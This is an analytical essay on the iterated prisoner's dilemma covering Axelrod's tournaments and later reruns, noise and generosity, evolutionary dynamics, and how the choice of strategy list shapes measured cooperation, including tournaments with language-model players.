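A program called Tester accounts for much of tit-for-two-tats' poor result. Tester defects on the first move to test the other player's response. If the other player ever defects, Tester cooperates and then plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise it soon starts defecting every other move. Tit-for-two-tats never sees two defections in a row, so it cooperates throughout and alternately scores 0 and 3 points, an average of about 1.5 a move. This matches Axelrod's results, in which tit-for-two-tats earned about 227 points against Tester, compared with 452 for tit-for-tat. Tester gained little overall from exploiting other programs this way and finished 46th.

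Some contestants in Axelrod's second tournament had learned from the first that forgiving strategies do well, and others that they could do well by exploiting people who had learned this. Neither group won. But the exploiters entered partly because Axelrod had published his advice, so publishing a finding that was accurate for the first set of contestants helped make it inaccurate for the second.

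### Did Axelrod test for this?

Axelrod knew that a program that won against one set of entrants might not win against another. He found that a program's scores against five of the 63 programs (counting the random one) accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in overall scores. He treated each of the five as the representative of a larger group, and the unexplained variation as a sixth group. He then recalculated the tournament six times, each time making a different group five times as large.

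Tit-for-tat won five of the six recalculated tournaments and came second in the other. The overall rankings also stayed fairly similar to those in the actual tournament, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. The program that beat tit-for-tat had come 49th in the actual tournament. It starts by cooperating and then tests how much it can defect without retaliation, which worked well against the group that Axelrod had enlarged.

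He also simulated a thousand generations in which successful programs became more common. Tit-for-tat never lost its lead. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, spread for about two hundred generations and then died out as the programs it exploited disappeared.

Both tests are good evidence that tit-for-tat's second win didn't depend on the exact mix of submitted programs. Neither could show what would happen if someone entered a new program, because they only changed the shares of programs already submitted. For example, reweighting the first tournament's entries would not have revealed that tit-for-two-tats, which nobody had entered, could have won.

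Rapoport and colleagues divided the first tournament's fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and worked through all the possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42.1 per cent of cases, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 per cent, and the program that originally came sixth won 24.8 per cent.

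The two-stage format has this effect because it changes the field. Finalists play only each other, they are nearly always nice, and the kingmakers have been eliminated, so the contest is very close. In the printed scores, when the eight nice programs play only each other and themselves, the best and worst totals differ by just five points out of nearly 4,800. The two-stage results therefore show that tit-for-tat's lead came from its matches with less cooperative programs, but they don't show that it does badly with cooperative ones.

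Rapoport and colleagues also counted how many matches each program won, as most sports leagues do. Tit-for-tat won none, because it never defects more often than its opponent and so can't outscore it. Across all programs, the ranking by wins had almost no relation to the ranking by points (a correlation of −0.10), and in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs the relation was clearly negative (−0.45). This weakens Axelrod's conclusions less than it may seem to, because a player who wants points has no reason to care about beating the other player. Always defect never loses a match, but two copies of it earn 1 point each per round when they could have had 3.

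Their last objection concerns the payoffs. In older experiments with people, cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 per cent across seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma. They suspect that tit-for-tat would no longer win if the payoffs for one-sided defection were much more extreme. This remains a conjecture, and nobody can check it by rerunning the first tournament, because the program code is lost. Axelrod's reweighted tournaments don't test it either, because he kept the format, scoring and payoffs the same in all of them.

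### New entrants in the old tournament

The code for the second tournament survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got it running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Several programs make random choices, so the result varies from run to run. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31 per cent. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, and he might have announced a different winner with different random numbers.

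Borufsen's program normally plays much like tit-for-tat, but has ways to escape mutual or alternating defections. Every 25 moves, it checks whether the other player looks random or hostile, and if so, it starts defecting.

Knight and colleagues then took 209 new strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library. They added these to the tournament one, two, three or four at a time, in every possible combination, which Axelrod could not do.

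| Strategies added | Tournaments | Won by tit-for-tat | Won by Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | about 1.5 million | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | about 77 million | 75% | 22% |

Knight and colleagues say that one extra entrant raises tit-for-tat's chance of winning from 63 to 85 per cent. That comparison is doubtful because the figures in the table come from scores averaged over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck that made individual runs differ. Knight and colleagues also don't explain why tit-for-tat recovers when a fourth strategy joins.

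A strategy can change who wins a tournament without winning it. In the first row, where one newcomer was added, an original program won every time, but 32 of the 209 newcomers caused tit-for-tat to lose first place to another original program.

In these experiments the original programs always made up most of the field. When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 strategies together, tit-for-tat was not among the top sixteen. Borufsen's program, the best of the original entries, came sixteenth, and researchers had trained most of the strategies above it by computer rather than designing them by hand. The trained strategies cooperated well with each other and appeared to exploit weaker opponents. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also note that researchers regularly propose strategies that outperform tit-for-tat. Each such claim should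 specify which strategies competed.

Even a little noise changed the rankings of the original entrants. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of flipping, tit-for-tat fell below tenth place.

### Winning matches against scoring points

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies that can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. The *extortionate* members of the family guarantee themselves the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, such a strategy can enforce

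own average score − 1 = 2 × (other player's average score − 1)

One way to do it is to cooperate with probability 8/9 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after being exploited, 1/3 after exploiting the other player, and never after both defected. Against a player that always cooperates, this strategy cooperates three quarters of the time and averages 3.5 points a round, while the other player averages 2.25. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2.5 and 1.25, which satisfies the equation.

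Tit-for-tat is much harder to extort. In a long match its average score nearly equals its opponent's, and two equal scores satisfy the equation only if both are 1. The match therefore ends in mutual defection, as it does when the extortionate strategy plays a copy of itself. So an extortionate strategy can lose almost no matches in a long tournament and still finish with few points if most of its opponents retaliate.

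In 2012, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament that added extortionate and generous strategies to a small collection of classical ones. The ranking by score again differed from the ranking by matches won. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of strategies*, a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgives a third of defections came second on average score but only eighteenth on matches won. Tit-for-two-tats, which would have won Axelrod's first tournament but came 24th in his second, was third on score.

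Knight and colleagues later combined Stewart and Plotkin's strategies with Axelrod's second field. The winner was a generous relative of the extortionate strategies, which loses two points for every point by which its partner falls short of full cooperation. Borufsen's program came second, generous tit-for-tat third and tit-for-tat fourth. The cooperation rates are as revealing as the ranking:

| Strategy | Stewart and Plotkin's field | Both fields combined | Axelrod's second field |
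|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 73% | 89% | 92% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 89% | 94% | not entered |

Tit-for-tat cooperates about as often as its opponents do, and its cooperation rate was 19 percentage points lower against Stewart and Plotkin's entrants than against Axelrod's. Generous tit-for-tat's cooperation rate changed less between the two tournaments because it sometimes cooperates with players that defect.

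If results vary this much, it makes sense to look at many fields at once and ask what their winners have in common. Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper did this with a large number of randomly composed tournaments. Knight and colleagues list the traits that went with success:

- being a little envious of the other player's score
- never defecting first, if there is no noise or the match is known to be long
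- answering both cooperation and defection, with quick retaliation in short matches and generosity under noise
- being clever
- adapting to how cooperative the field is on average

Axelrod had also recommended being nice, retaliating and forgiving, but the larger collection of tournaments contradicts his advice to avoid envy and keep strategies simple. The last trait on the list matters most here because, if the best amount of cooperation depends on how much everyone else cooperates, the winner's cooperation rate partly reflects the field it won in.

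### Language models enter the field

The ten classical strategies in Payne and Alloui-Cros's population included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, suspicious tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift and a random player, but neither always-cooperate nor always-defect. One entrant, which they call Bayesian, guesses which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best reply. They tested five language models, all dated by late 2026. The first generation was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the second was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku joined for a final tournament among language models, in which the only other entrants were the Bayesian and random players.

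The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round, which the models knew. The table shows their cooperation rates.

| Chance of ending | Other entrants | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, older models | Ten classical strategies | 63% | 81% |
| 25%, older models | Ten classical strategies | 47% | 80% |
| 10%, newer models | Ten classical strategies | 85% | 88% |
| 25%, newer models | Ten classical strategies | 77% | 87% |
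| 75%, newer models | Ten classical strategies | 2% | 96% |
| 10%, newer models | Claude, Bayesian, random | 93% | 96% |

When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, matches lasted about 1.3 rounds on average, so defecting was clearly the better way to score points. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, while GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated. Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen of the 24 places. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which also opens with a defection, took the other eight.

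Gemini's rapid growth depended on starting in a cooperative field. Seven of the ten classical strategies always cooperate on the first move, and most matches lasted only one move. Once those strategies had gone, Gemini was mostly playing against other defectors. This also explains why GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17 points a move over the whole tournament, close to Gemini's 2.21, even though GPT-4o mini died out and Gemini took over. GPT-4o mini was gone after the second of five phases, so its average covers only the period when there were still plenty of cooperators to play with.

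Payne and Alloui-Cros also point out that Gemini cooperated more among language models, and infer that it had realised it was no longer facing simple automatons. The change in opponents alone could explain this. A model that responds to cooperation with cooperation will cooperate more against GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which both cooperated about 96 per cent of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini's pattern of responses in this tournament as consistent with its behaviour elsewhere, which fits the simpler explanation better.

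Replacing the two language models, which filled only four of the 24 starting places, seems to have affected the classical strategies too. With the older models and a 10 per cent chance of a match ending after each round, win-stay, lose-shift grew from two copies to six and grim trigger from two to five. With the newer models, both stayed at two and the Bayesian player grew to seven. This is weak evidence, however, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main tournaments only once, with random match lengths.

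Rounding in the population rule is another problem, because two copies of a strategy stay at two unless it scores about 12 per cent above the average or 13 per cent below it. In the tournament with newer models and a 25 per cent chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a sign of balance between different styles of play, but the strategies may have had real differences in score that were too small to change a population of this size.

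A bigger field doesn't necessarily give clearer results. Singh and colleagues report that language models matched or beat the best of their 240 classical strategies, with an average advantage of 12.6 wins. Their main text doesn't name the models or give a ranking, so readers can't tell how dated the models are or which strategies they beat. Wins are also a poor basis for comparison with tit-for-tat, which never wins a match, so an agent can beat it on that measure by outscoring just one opponent in the whole tournament.

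Singh and colleagues also report a cooperation rate of 81.4 per cent and a payoff of 4.25 for the models against fixed strategies, but these figures are hard to reconcile. At the paper's stated payoffs, an agent that cooperates that often can't average more than about 3.4 points a round, even if its opponents always cooperate. Either the two numbers cover different rounds or the payoff is on another scale. Until someone clears this up, the tournament is weak evidence about how cooperative language models are.

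### Picking the field by hand or opening the doors

Payne and Alloui-Cros chose their opponents themselves, as most evaluators do. This makes the results easy to interpret, since everyone knows what each opponent does. But organisers are unlikely to include a strategy they haven't thought of. Axelrod's open call produced Tester, which exposed a weakness in tit-for-two-tats that he had missed in his analysis of the first tournament.

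Open entry has its own biases. Knight and colleagues note that many people designed their programs for the second tournament to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate well with it, because they knew it had won the first. As a result, the field was unusually cooperative (75 per cent of all moves), which suited tit-for-tat, and it won again. The second win is therefore not quite independent confirmation of the first.

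Results also depend on how many programs each competitor may enter. In the 2004 tournament that Rapoport and colleagues analysed, competitors could submit several, and many did. A competitor with enough entries can supply some of their best program's opponents, for example helpers that recognise it by its opening moves and let it exploit them.

Using a library such as Axelrod-Python partly avoids the influence of the organiser's taste and the entrants' tactics, but the library holds only what researchers happened to publish and contribute. It contains many variations on a few popular ideas, so a strategy that does well against one variation also scores well against the others. None of these ways of choosing entrants gives a sample of the agents that a deployed system will meet, because that would require knowing something about the deployment.

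### A cooperative winner in a field of defectors

A tournament score compares one entry with the others, so a cooperative strategy can come first even when almost none of the entries cooperate. Tit-for-tat's victories are therefore not necessarily good news about cooperation in general, though people often read them that way.

Suppose that two copies of tit-for-tat and eight copies of always defect play a round robin with 200-round matches. The tit-for-tat players each earn 600 points from their match together and 199 from each match with a defector, an average of about 244 per match. The defectors earn 204 from each match with a tit-for-tat player and 200 from each match with another defector, an average of about 201. Tit-for-tat wins because its two copies play each other, even though they cooperate in less than 12 per cent of their moves and only 2.3 per cent of all moves in the tournament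 are cooperative.

Conversely, if one defector enters a tournament with nine players that always cooperate, the defector wins every match by 1,000 points to nil, even though 90 per cent of moves in the tournament are cooperative.

Axelrod's first tournament was a milder case of a cooperative strategy winning in a mixed field. Tit-for-tat averaged 504 points, compared with about 411 for the whole field. It scored about 600 in each of ten matches and between 225 and 441 in the other five. In its match against a program that occasionally defected, both programs scored about 1.1 points a round, close to what they would have got by defecting throughout.

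A field's cooperation rate has to be measured from all its moves, because the winner's rate is a poor substitute. In Knight and colleagues' reruns of the second tournament, tit-for-tat cooperated in 92 per cent of its moves and the field in 75 per cent. With 1 per cent noise, the field's rate fell to 65 per cent, and the new winner cooperated in only 61 per cent of its moves.

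## What changes when a conditional or forgiving strategy is added?

If the only strategies in a population are always cooperate and always defect, defection takes over from any starting mix that includes some defectors. At a continuation probability of 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average, a cooperator earns 30 points from another cooperator and nothing from a defector. A defector earns 50 points from a cooperator and 10 from another defector, so it does better against both. Under replicator dynamics, defectors who start as 1 per cent of the population are the majority after nine generations. Longer matches don't help cooperators, because neither strategy responds to the other player. A simulation with only these two strategies therefore provides no evidence about agents that can retaliate.

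### Tit-for-tat against always defect

If the cooperators play tit-for-tat instead, two of them still earn 30 points each. Against a defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine later rounds, for a total of 9, and the defector gets 14. Two defectors earn 10 each.

With a defector as partner, a tit-for-tat player earns 1 point less than another defector would (9 instead of 10). With a tit-for-tat player as partner, it earns 16 points more (30 instead of 14). If x is the share of tit-for-tat in the population, the two strategies do equally well when

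16x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/17

Tit-for-tat takes over if it starts above 1/17 of the population, or about 6 per cent, and dies out if it starts below that. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues give a general formula for this invasion barrier in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. With the usual payoffs and an average of n rounds, the barrier is 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/7 at five rounds, 1/17 at ten and 1/197 at a hundred.

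The same two strategies can therefore produce full cooperation or none. A simulation that starts with equal numbers of both ends in full cooperation, but one that starts with one tit-for-tat player per hundred ends in no cooperation unless matches last more than about fifty rounds.

In a finite population, a strategy can get past the invasion barrier by luck. Nowak and colleagues compared a lone tit-for-tat player's chance of taking over with 1/N, the chance it would have in a population of N if payoffs made no difference. When payoffs affect reproduction only slightly and the population is large, tit-for-tat's chance exceeds 1/N if the invasion barrier is below one third. With the usual payoffs, this requires matches that average more than three rounds. Very small populations need longer matches (more than 6.75 rounds with four players and 10.5 with three), because the points a defector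 gains from tit-for-tat help one of its few competitors. In very large populations, selection against a rare strategy is too consistent for luck to overcome. Tit-for-tat's prospects are best at intermediate population sizes, so the number of simulated agents also affects the result.

### One slip in a hundred moves

Without noise, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat are indistinguishable when they play their own copies. To see how noise separates them, take two identical players that respond only to the other's last move. Let p and q again be their chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, this time including slips. If each player cooperates with probability c in one round, then in the next round it cooperates with probability cp + (1 − c)q. In the long run the two probabilities are equal, so

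c = q/(1 − p + q)

At 1 per cent noise, tit-for-tat has p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, so c = 0.01/0.02, or 50 per cent. Generous tit-for-tat, set to forgive a third of defections, has p = 0.99 and q = 0.337, so c = 0.337/0.347, or about 97 per cent. The next table shows the results of the same calculation at other noise levels. Win-stay, lose-shift needs a slightly longer calculation because it also responds to its own last move.

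| Strategy, playing its own copy | 0.1% noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% | 99% | 92% | 64% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a third | 99.7% | 97% | 79% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 99.7% | 97% | 76% |

Tit-for-tat's figure is the same in every column because slips start runs of retaliation exactly as often as they end them. Less noise only slows the decline. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, pointed out that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise, and that some unconditional generosity solves the problem.

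These are long-run figures, and most evaluations are short. At 1 per cent noise, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in about 95 per cent of their moves over ten rounds, 71 per cent over a hundred, and 50 per cent in the long run. Two generous players that forgive a third of defections cooperate in 97 or 98 per cent of their moves over all of these lengths. Adding a generous strategy to the list might therefore raise measured cooperation by 3 percentage points in a ten-round test and by 26 in a hundred-round one.

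### How much to forgive

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, set generosity, the share of defections forgiven, at

the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs, the two terms are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so the answer is one third.

Both terms limit how often a generous player can forgive before its partner gains by exploiting it. One covers a partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The partner gains 2 points when it defects (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. If retaliation follows at least two thirds of defections, the expected loss is at least 2 points, so the partner gains nothing by defecting. The generous player can therefore forgive up to one third of defections. The other term covers a partner that always defects. It earns 5 points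 when forgiven and 1 when not, so its average exceeds the 3 points for mutual cooperation only if the generous player forgives more than half the time.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated a population with a hundred strategies in equal shares. They drew p and q at random for 99 of them and added one by hand that was very close to tit-for-tat. At first the strategies nearest to always defect spread by exploiting the many indiscriminate cooperators. Once those cooperators were gone, the near-copy of tit-for-tat replaced the defectors. Much later, the strategy nearest to p = 1 and q = 1/3 took over. The added strategy may well have been essential, since 99 random draws could easily have produced no strategy strict enough to beat the defectors.

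### Why generosity makes cooperation harder to start

Generosity can lower a player's score when most of the population defects. In a very long match without noise, a player that forgives a third of defections averages 2/3 of a point per round against always defect, and the defector averages 7/3. Compared with always defecting, the generous player loses 1/3 of a point per round when its partner is a defector (2/3 instead of 1) and gains 2/3 when its partner is also generous (3 instead of 7/3). It breaks even when generous players make up 1/3 of the population. Tit-for-tat loses only one point against a defector over the whole match, so in a very long match it breaks even at a share close to zero.

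The first column of figures below is the long-run result at 1 per cent noise. The other two assume no noise.

| Share of defections forgiven | Cooperation between copies | Share needed against always defect, ten rounds | Share needed, very long matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 6% | Almost none |
| 10% | 92% | 13% | 6% |
| One third | 97% | 50% | 33% |
| Half | 98% | Cannot spread | Cannot spread |

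Forgiving 10 per cent of defections brings most of the benefit of forgiving a third, with a small fraction of the losses. A third is the highest rate a player can sustain once cooperation is established, and it is a poor choice for a newcomer among defectors.

### Always cooperate comes back

In a population of tit-for-tat players without noise, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so in a finite population their share drifts up and down by chance. In ten-round matches, a defector earns 50 points from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, while everyone else earns about 30. Once more than four ninths of the population cooperates unconditionally, a defector earns more than 30 on average and defection spreads. If the other players forgive a third of defections, the defector earns 26 from each of them instead of 14, and defection spreads once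 more than a sixth of the population cooperates unconditionally.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat in finite populations with mutation. The population cycled from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperate, and back to always defect. Always defect was the only *strict Nash equilibrium*, meaning the only strategy that does strictly better against itself than any other strategy does against it. Even so, the average over time could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat. This is probably because always cooperate replaces tit-for-tat more or less by luck, which is slow, while defectors quickly overrun unconditional cooperators.

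The same three strategies can also produce the opposite result. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) models a large population playing an endlessly repeated game, with occasional mistakes and rare mutations. When only tit-for-tat and always defect are available, the population spends practically all its time playing tit-for-tat. Adding always cooperate makes it spend practically all its time playing always defect instead, which removes nearly all the cooperation.

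Noise is an important part of the explanation because it gives always cooperate an advantage over tit-for-tat. At 1 per cent noise and the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round with each other because they spend half their time retaliating, while an unconditional cooperator among them averages 2.96. Always cooperate can therefore spread by selection rather than only by chance, which moves the population towards the point where defectors can return. If the other players are more generous and forgive a third of defections, an unconditional cooperator earns almost exactly what they do.

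Cycles can also occur without the random fluctuations of small populations. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added mutation and a small cost for playing tit-for-tat to replicator dynamics, and found that for some values the shares of the three strategies rise and fall indefinitely. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, found regular and chaotic swings in the overall level of cooperation among strategies that respond only to the previous round. They also found that adding generous tit-for-tat greatly increased overall cooperation. When a population cycles like this, the cooperation rate at the end of a run depends mostly on when the researchers stopped it, so an average over many cycles is far more informative.

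Adding defectors can increase cooperation. In *Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations*, Szöllősi and Derényi (2007) used nearly the usual payoffs and ten rounds, and deducted 0.8 points per match from tit-for-tat to reflect its greater complexity. Only always defect survived in a single well-mixed population. When they divided the population into many local groups with some movement between them, cooperation could persist in some groups while others consisted almost entirely of defectors. The defectors who kept arriving prevented always cooperate from displacing tit-for-tat.

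This works because tit-for-tat earns 0.8 points less than always cooperate from each cooperative partner but 7.3 points more from each defector. It therefore does better when defectors make up more than about 10 per cent of the group. An evaluator who removes defectors to help cooperation may also remove the reason to retaliate.

### Another way to repair mistakes

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes without any random element. After an accidental defection, two players using it defect together once and then go back to cooperating. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, reported that it did surprisingly well in simulations with mutation and selection.

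Imhof and colleagues say that generous tit-for-tat corrects mistakes less efficiently than win-stay, lose-shift, which is true if efficiency is measured in rounds. With generosity of a third, two generous tit-for-tat players need three rounds on average before both cooperate again, counting the round with the slip, while two win-stay, lose-shift players need two. But each slip leads to an average of three defections under either strategy, including the slip itself, because both win-stay, lose-shift players defect in one of their two rounds. This is why both strategies come out at 97 per cent in the noise table. At the usual payoffs, the generous pair loses fewer points, because mutual defection gives two players their lowest combined score.

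Win-stay, lose-shift has a clearer advantage over always cooperate, because it exploits players that never retaliate. After defecting against one by mistake, it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. In a long noisy match, it earns about 4 points per round while always cooperate earns only 1.5. Always cooperate therefore can't drift into a population of win-stay, lose-shift players. This protection depends on noise, since without mistakes the two strategies would always cooperate with each other.

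Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against always defect, with which it cooperates every other round. Imhof and colleagues measured how serious this weakness is in the donation game, a simplified prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up a payoff of c so that the other player gains b. They added strategies to the list and calculated which ones a large population with rare mutations would end up playing.

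| Strategy list | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| Always defect, tit-for-tat, always cooperate | Always defect |
| Always defect, win-stay, lose-shift (with or without always cooperate) | Win-stay, lose-shift if b is more than 3 times c and selection is weak enough |
| All four | Win-stay, lose-shift if b is more than twice c |

In the last two rows, always defect wins if the benefit b is too small. Adding tit-for-tat lowers this threshold from three times the cost to twice the cost, although tit-for-tat itself never wins in that row. It breaks up the population of defectors, which win-stay, lose-shift would otherwise have to displace on its own, and win-stay, lose-shift then only has to hold its position. If an evaluator dropped tit-for-tat because its share always ended up near zero, the outcome at a benefit of 2.5 times the cost would change from nearly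 full cooperation to nearly none.

This result doesn't carry over to the usual payoffs. For win-stay, lose-shift to resist defectors in long matches, R must exceed (T + P)/2, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 both sides equal 3. With 1 per cent noise, a defector averages 2.985 points per round against win-stay, lose-shift players, who average 2.95 with each other. In ten-round matches without noise, the figures are about 31 and 30 points per match. Always defect therefore wins from any starting mix of the two. A slightly different version of win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after only nine in ten mutual defections, can reverse this by holding defectors to about 2.9 points per round in long matches without noise. Such variants could appear in the simulations where Nowak and Sigmund found win-stay, lose-shift so successful, because those used probabilistic strategies, but they can't appear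 when a fixed list contains only the textbook version.

Win-stay, lose-shift repairs mistakes when both players move at the same time, but Imhof and colleagues note that it loses this ability when players take turns, as many software agents do.

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, studied how much repetition helps cooperation across whole families of strategies when players imitate their neighbours on a network. One family contains every deterministic rule that depends only on the other player's last move, such as tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect. None of these rules can both retaliate and repair a mistake. On a network where cooperation in a single-round game requires a benefit of 3 times the cost, their formula gives a requirement of 2 times the cost for endlessly repeated games without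 errors. Any errors at all raise the requirement back to 3 times the cost, so repetition no longer helps.

Win-stay, lose-shift belongs to the family of deterministic rules that also depend on the player's own last move. When there are no errors, the requirement for this family is about 1.5 times the cost. Repetition still helps cooperation at low error rates but makes it harder at higher ones. These results assume that payoffs only slightly influence whom players imitate.

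### Adding generosity to a list that already has the other four

Imhof and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding generous tit-for-tat to the four strategies in their last comparison. The population has 10,000 members, and the figures are long-run shares. The "limit" column uses Nowak and Sigmund's formula, which reduces to 1 − c/b in the donation game.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Always defect, without generous tit-for-tat | Limit on generosity | Generous tit-for-tat's share if it forgives 10% | If it forgives a third | If it forgives half |
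|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 33% | 63% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 92% | 50% | 67% | 49% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 60% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the upper two rows, generous tit-for-tat succeeds when its generosity is well below the limit and mostly fails at or above it. At the limit, a defector earns as much from a population of generous players as the generous players earn from each other. In the lower two rows, adding generous tit-for-tat makes almost no difference, because win-stay, lose-shift has already won.

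When mutations are this rare, nearly everyone plays the same strategy at any given time, so the shares can be converted into a rough cooperation rate. If noise is very low and the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, adding the version that forgives 10 per cent of defections raises cooperation from about 7 to about 70 per cent. Adding the version that forgives half, which is listed under the same name, raises it to only about 10 per cent.

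### Starting from a population of defectors

The next table shows how noise and the starting mix together affect the cooperation rate that the population eventually reaches. It assumes the usual payoffs, very long matches and replicator dynamics. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections, and the rest of the population starts out playing always defect.

| Starting share of other strategies | No noise | 1% noise |
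|---|---|---|
| 10% always cooperate | 0% | 1% |
| 10% win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 1% |
| 10% generous tit-for-tat | 0% | 1% |
| 40% generous tit-for-tat | 100% | 97% |
| 10% tit-for-tat | 100% | 50% |
| 5% tit-for-tat and 5% generous tit-for-tat | 100% | 97% |

The 1 per cent figures come from defectors cooperating by mistake. At 1 per cent noise, generous tit-for-tat needs a starting share of about 36 per cent to defeat the defectors on its own, while tit-for-tat needs less than 1 per cent. But after tit-for-tat defeats them, cooperation stays at 50 per cent. When the population starts with 5 per cent of each strategy, tit-for-tat spreads first. Once there are about half as many tit-for-tat players as defectors, generous tit-for-tat does better than tit-for-tat and eventually replaces it.

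Generous tit-for-tat falls from 5 per cent of the population to about 0.8 per cent before it becomes useful. A very large population can sustain such a small share, but in a population of 24, the size that Payne and Alloui-Cros used, one member is more than 4 per cent of the total. The generous strategy would probably disappear too early to help, and cooperation would settle at 50 per cent instead of 97.

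Mutation can bring a lost strategy back, so the assumed pattern of mutations is another hidden choice. Models usually assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any other strategy on the list. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other reasonable patterns for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found less cooperation than in known results. If defectors rarely switch directly to tit-for-tat, for instance, a population can remain at always defect for a long time, even though tit-for-tat is on the list and would displace always defect.

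## When does a short list of strategies overstate cooperation?

A short list overstates cooperation when it leaves out strategies that would exploit the cooperative ones on it. The risk is greatest in matches with an announced last round, where adding one missing strategy can end cooperation that looks completely secure when agents are limited to the list.

### Defecting one round earlier

An evaluation might let agents choose only among always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, in matches that both players know will last ten rounds. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. A player who switched to always cooperate would still earn 30, and one who switched to always defect would earn 14. Neither player can gain by switching to another strategy on the list, so mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, and an evaluator could report full cooperation.

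Now add a strategy that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat it earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, because tit-for-tat has no round left in which to retaliate. If everyone adopts it, they earn 28 each, and a player who starts defecting in round 9 earns 30. Every further step gains the same 2 points:

| Both players play tit-for-tat, but defect in | Each earns | A player who starts defecting one round earlier earns |
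|---|---|---|
| No fixed round | 30 | 32 |
| The last round | 28 | 30 |
| The last 2 rounds | 26 | 28 |
| The last 5 rounds | 20 | 22 |
| The last 9 rounds | 12 | 14 |
| All 10 rounds | 10 | – |

If the evaluator adds only the first few of these strategies, cooperation falls only part of the way. With the last-round defector on the list, the cooperative equilibrium has 90 per cent cooperation, and adding the next strategy lowers it to 80 per cent. Cooperation keeps falling in this way to 30 per cent, after which always defect does at least as well. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium on all these lists. The evaluator can therefore set the result, within wide limits, by choosing where the list stops.

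Cooperation can also unravel too slowly for a simulation to show it. Under replicator dynamics in 10-round matches, last-round defectors who start as 1 per cent of a tit-for-tat population need about 76 generations to become the majority. After 50 generations, about 98 per cent of all moves are still cooperative. In 200-round matches, where defecting in the last round adds 2 points to a score of 600 rather than 30, the defectors need roughly 1,500 generations, more than the 1,000 that Axelrod simulated for his second tournament.

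Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to the restricted set of strategies. The game limited to those strategies had a continuum of fully cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium with full defection. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finitely repeated game, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before cooperation eventually died out. The rules of Axelrod's second tournament announced a random ending, however, so entrants had a good reason not to count down to the final round.

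With a known ending, mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium among the three listed strategies but not when agents can use any strategy. If every round instead has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, no strategy earns more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat does, so mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium with or without the restriction.

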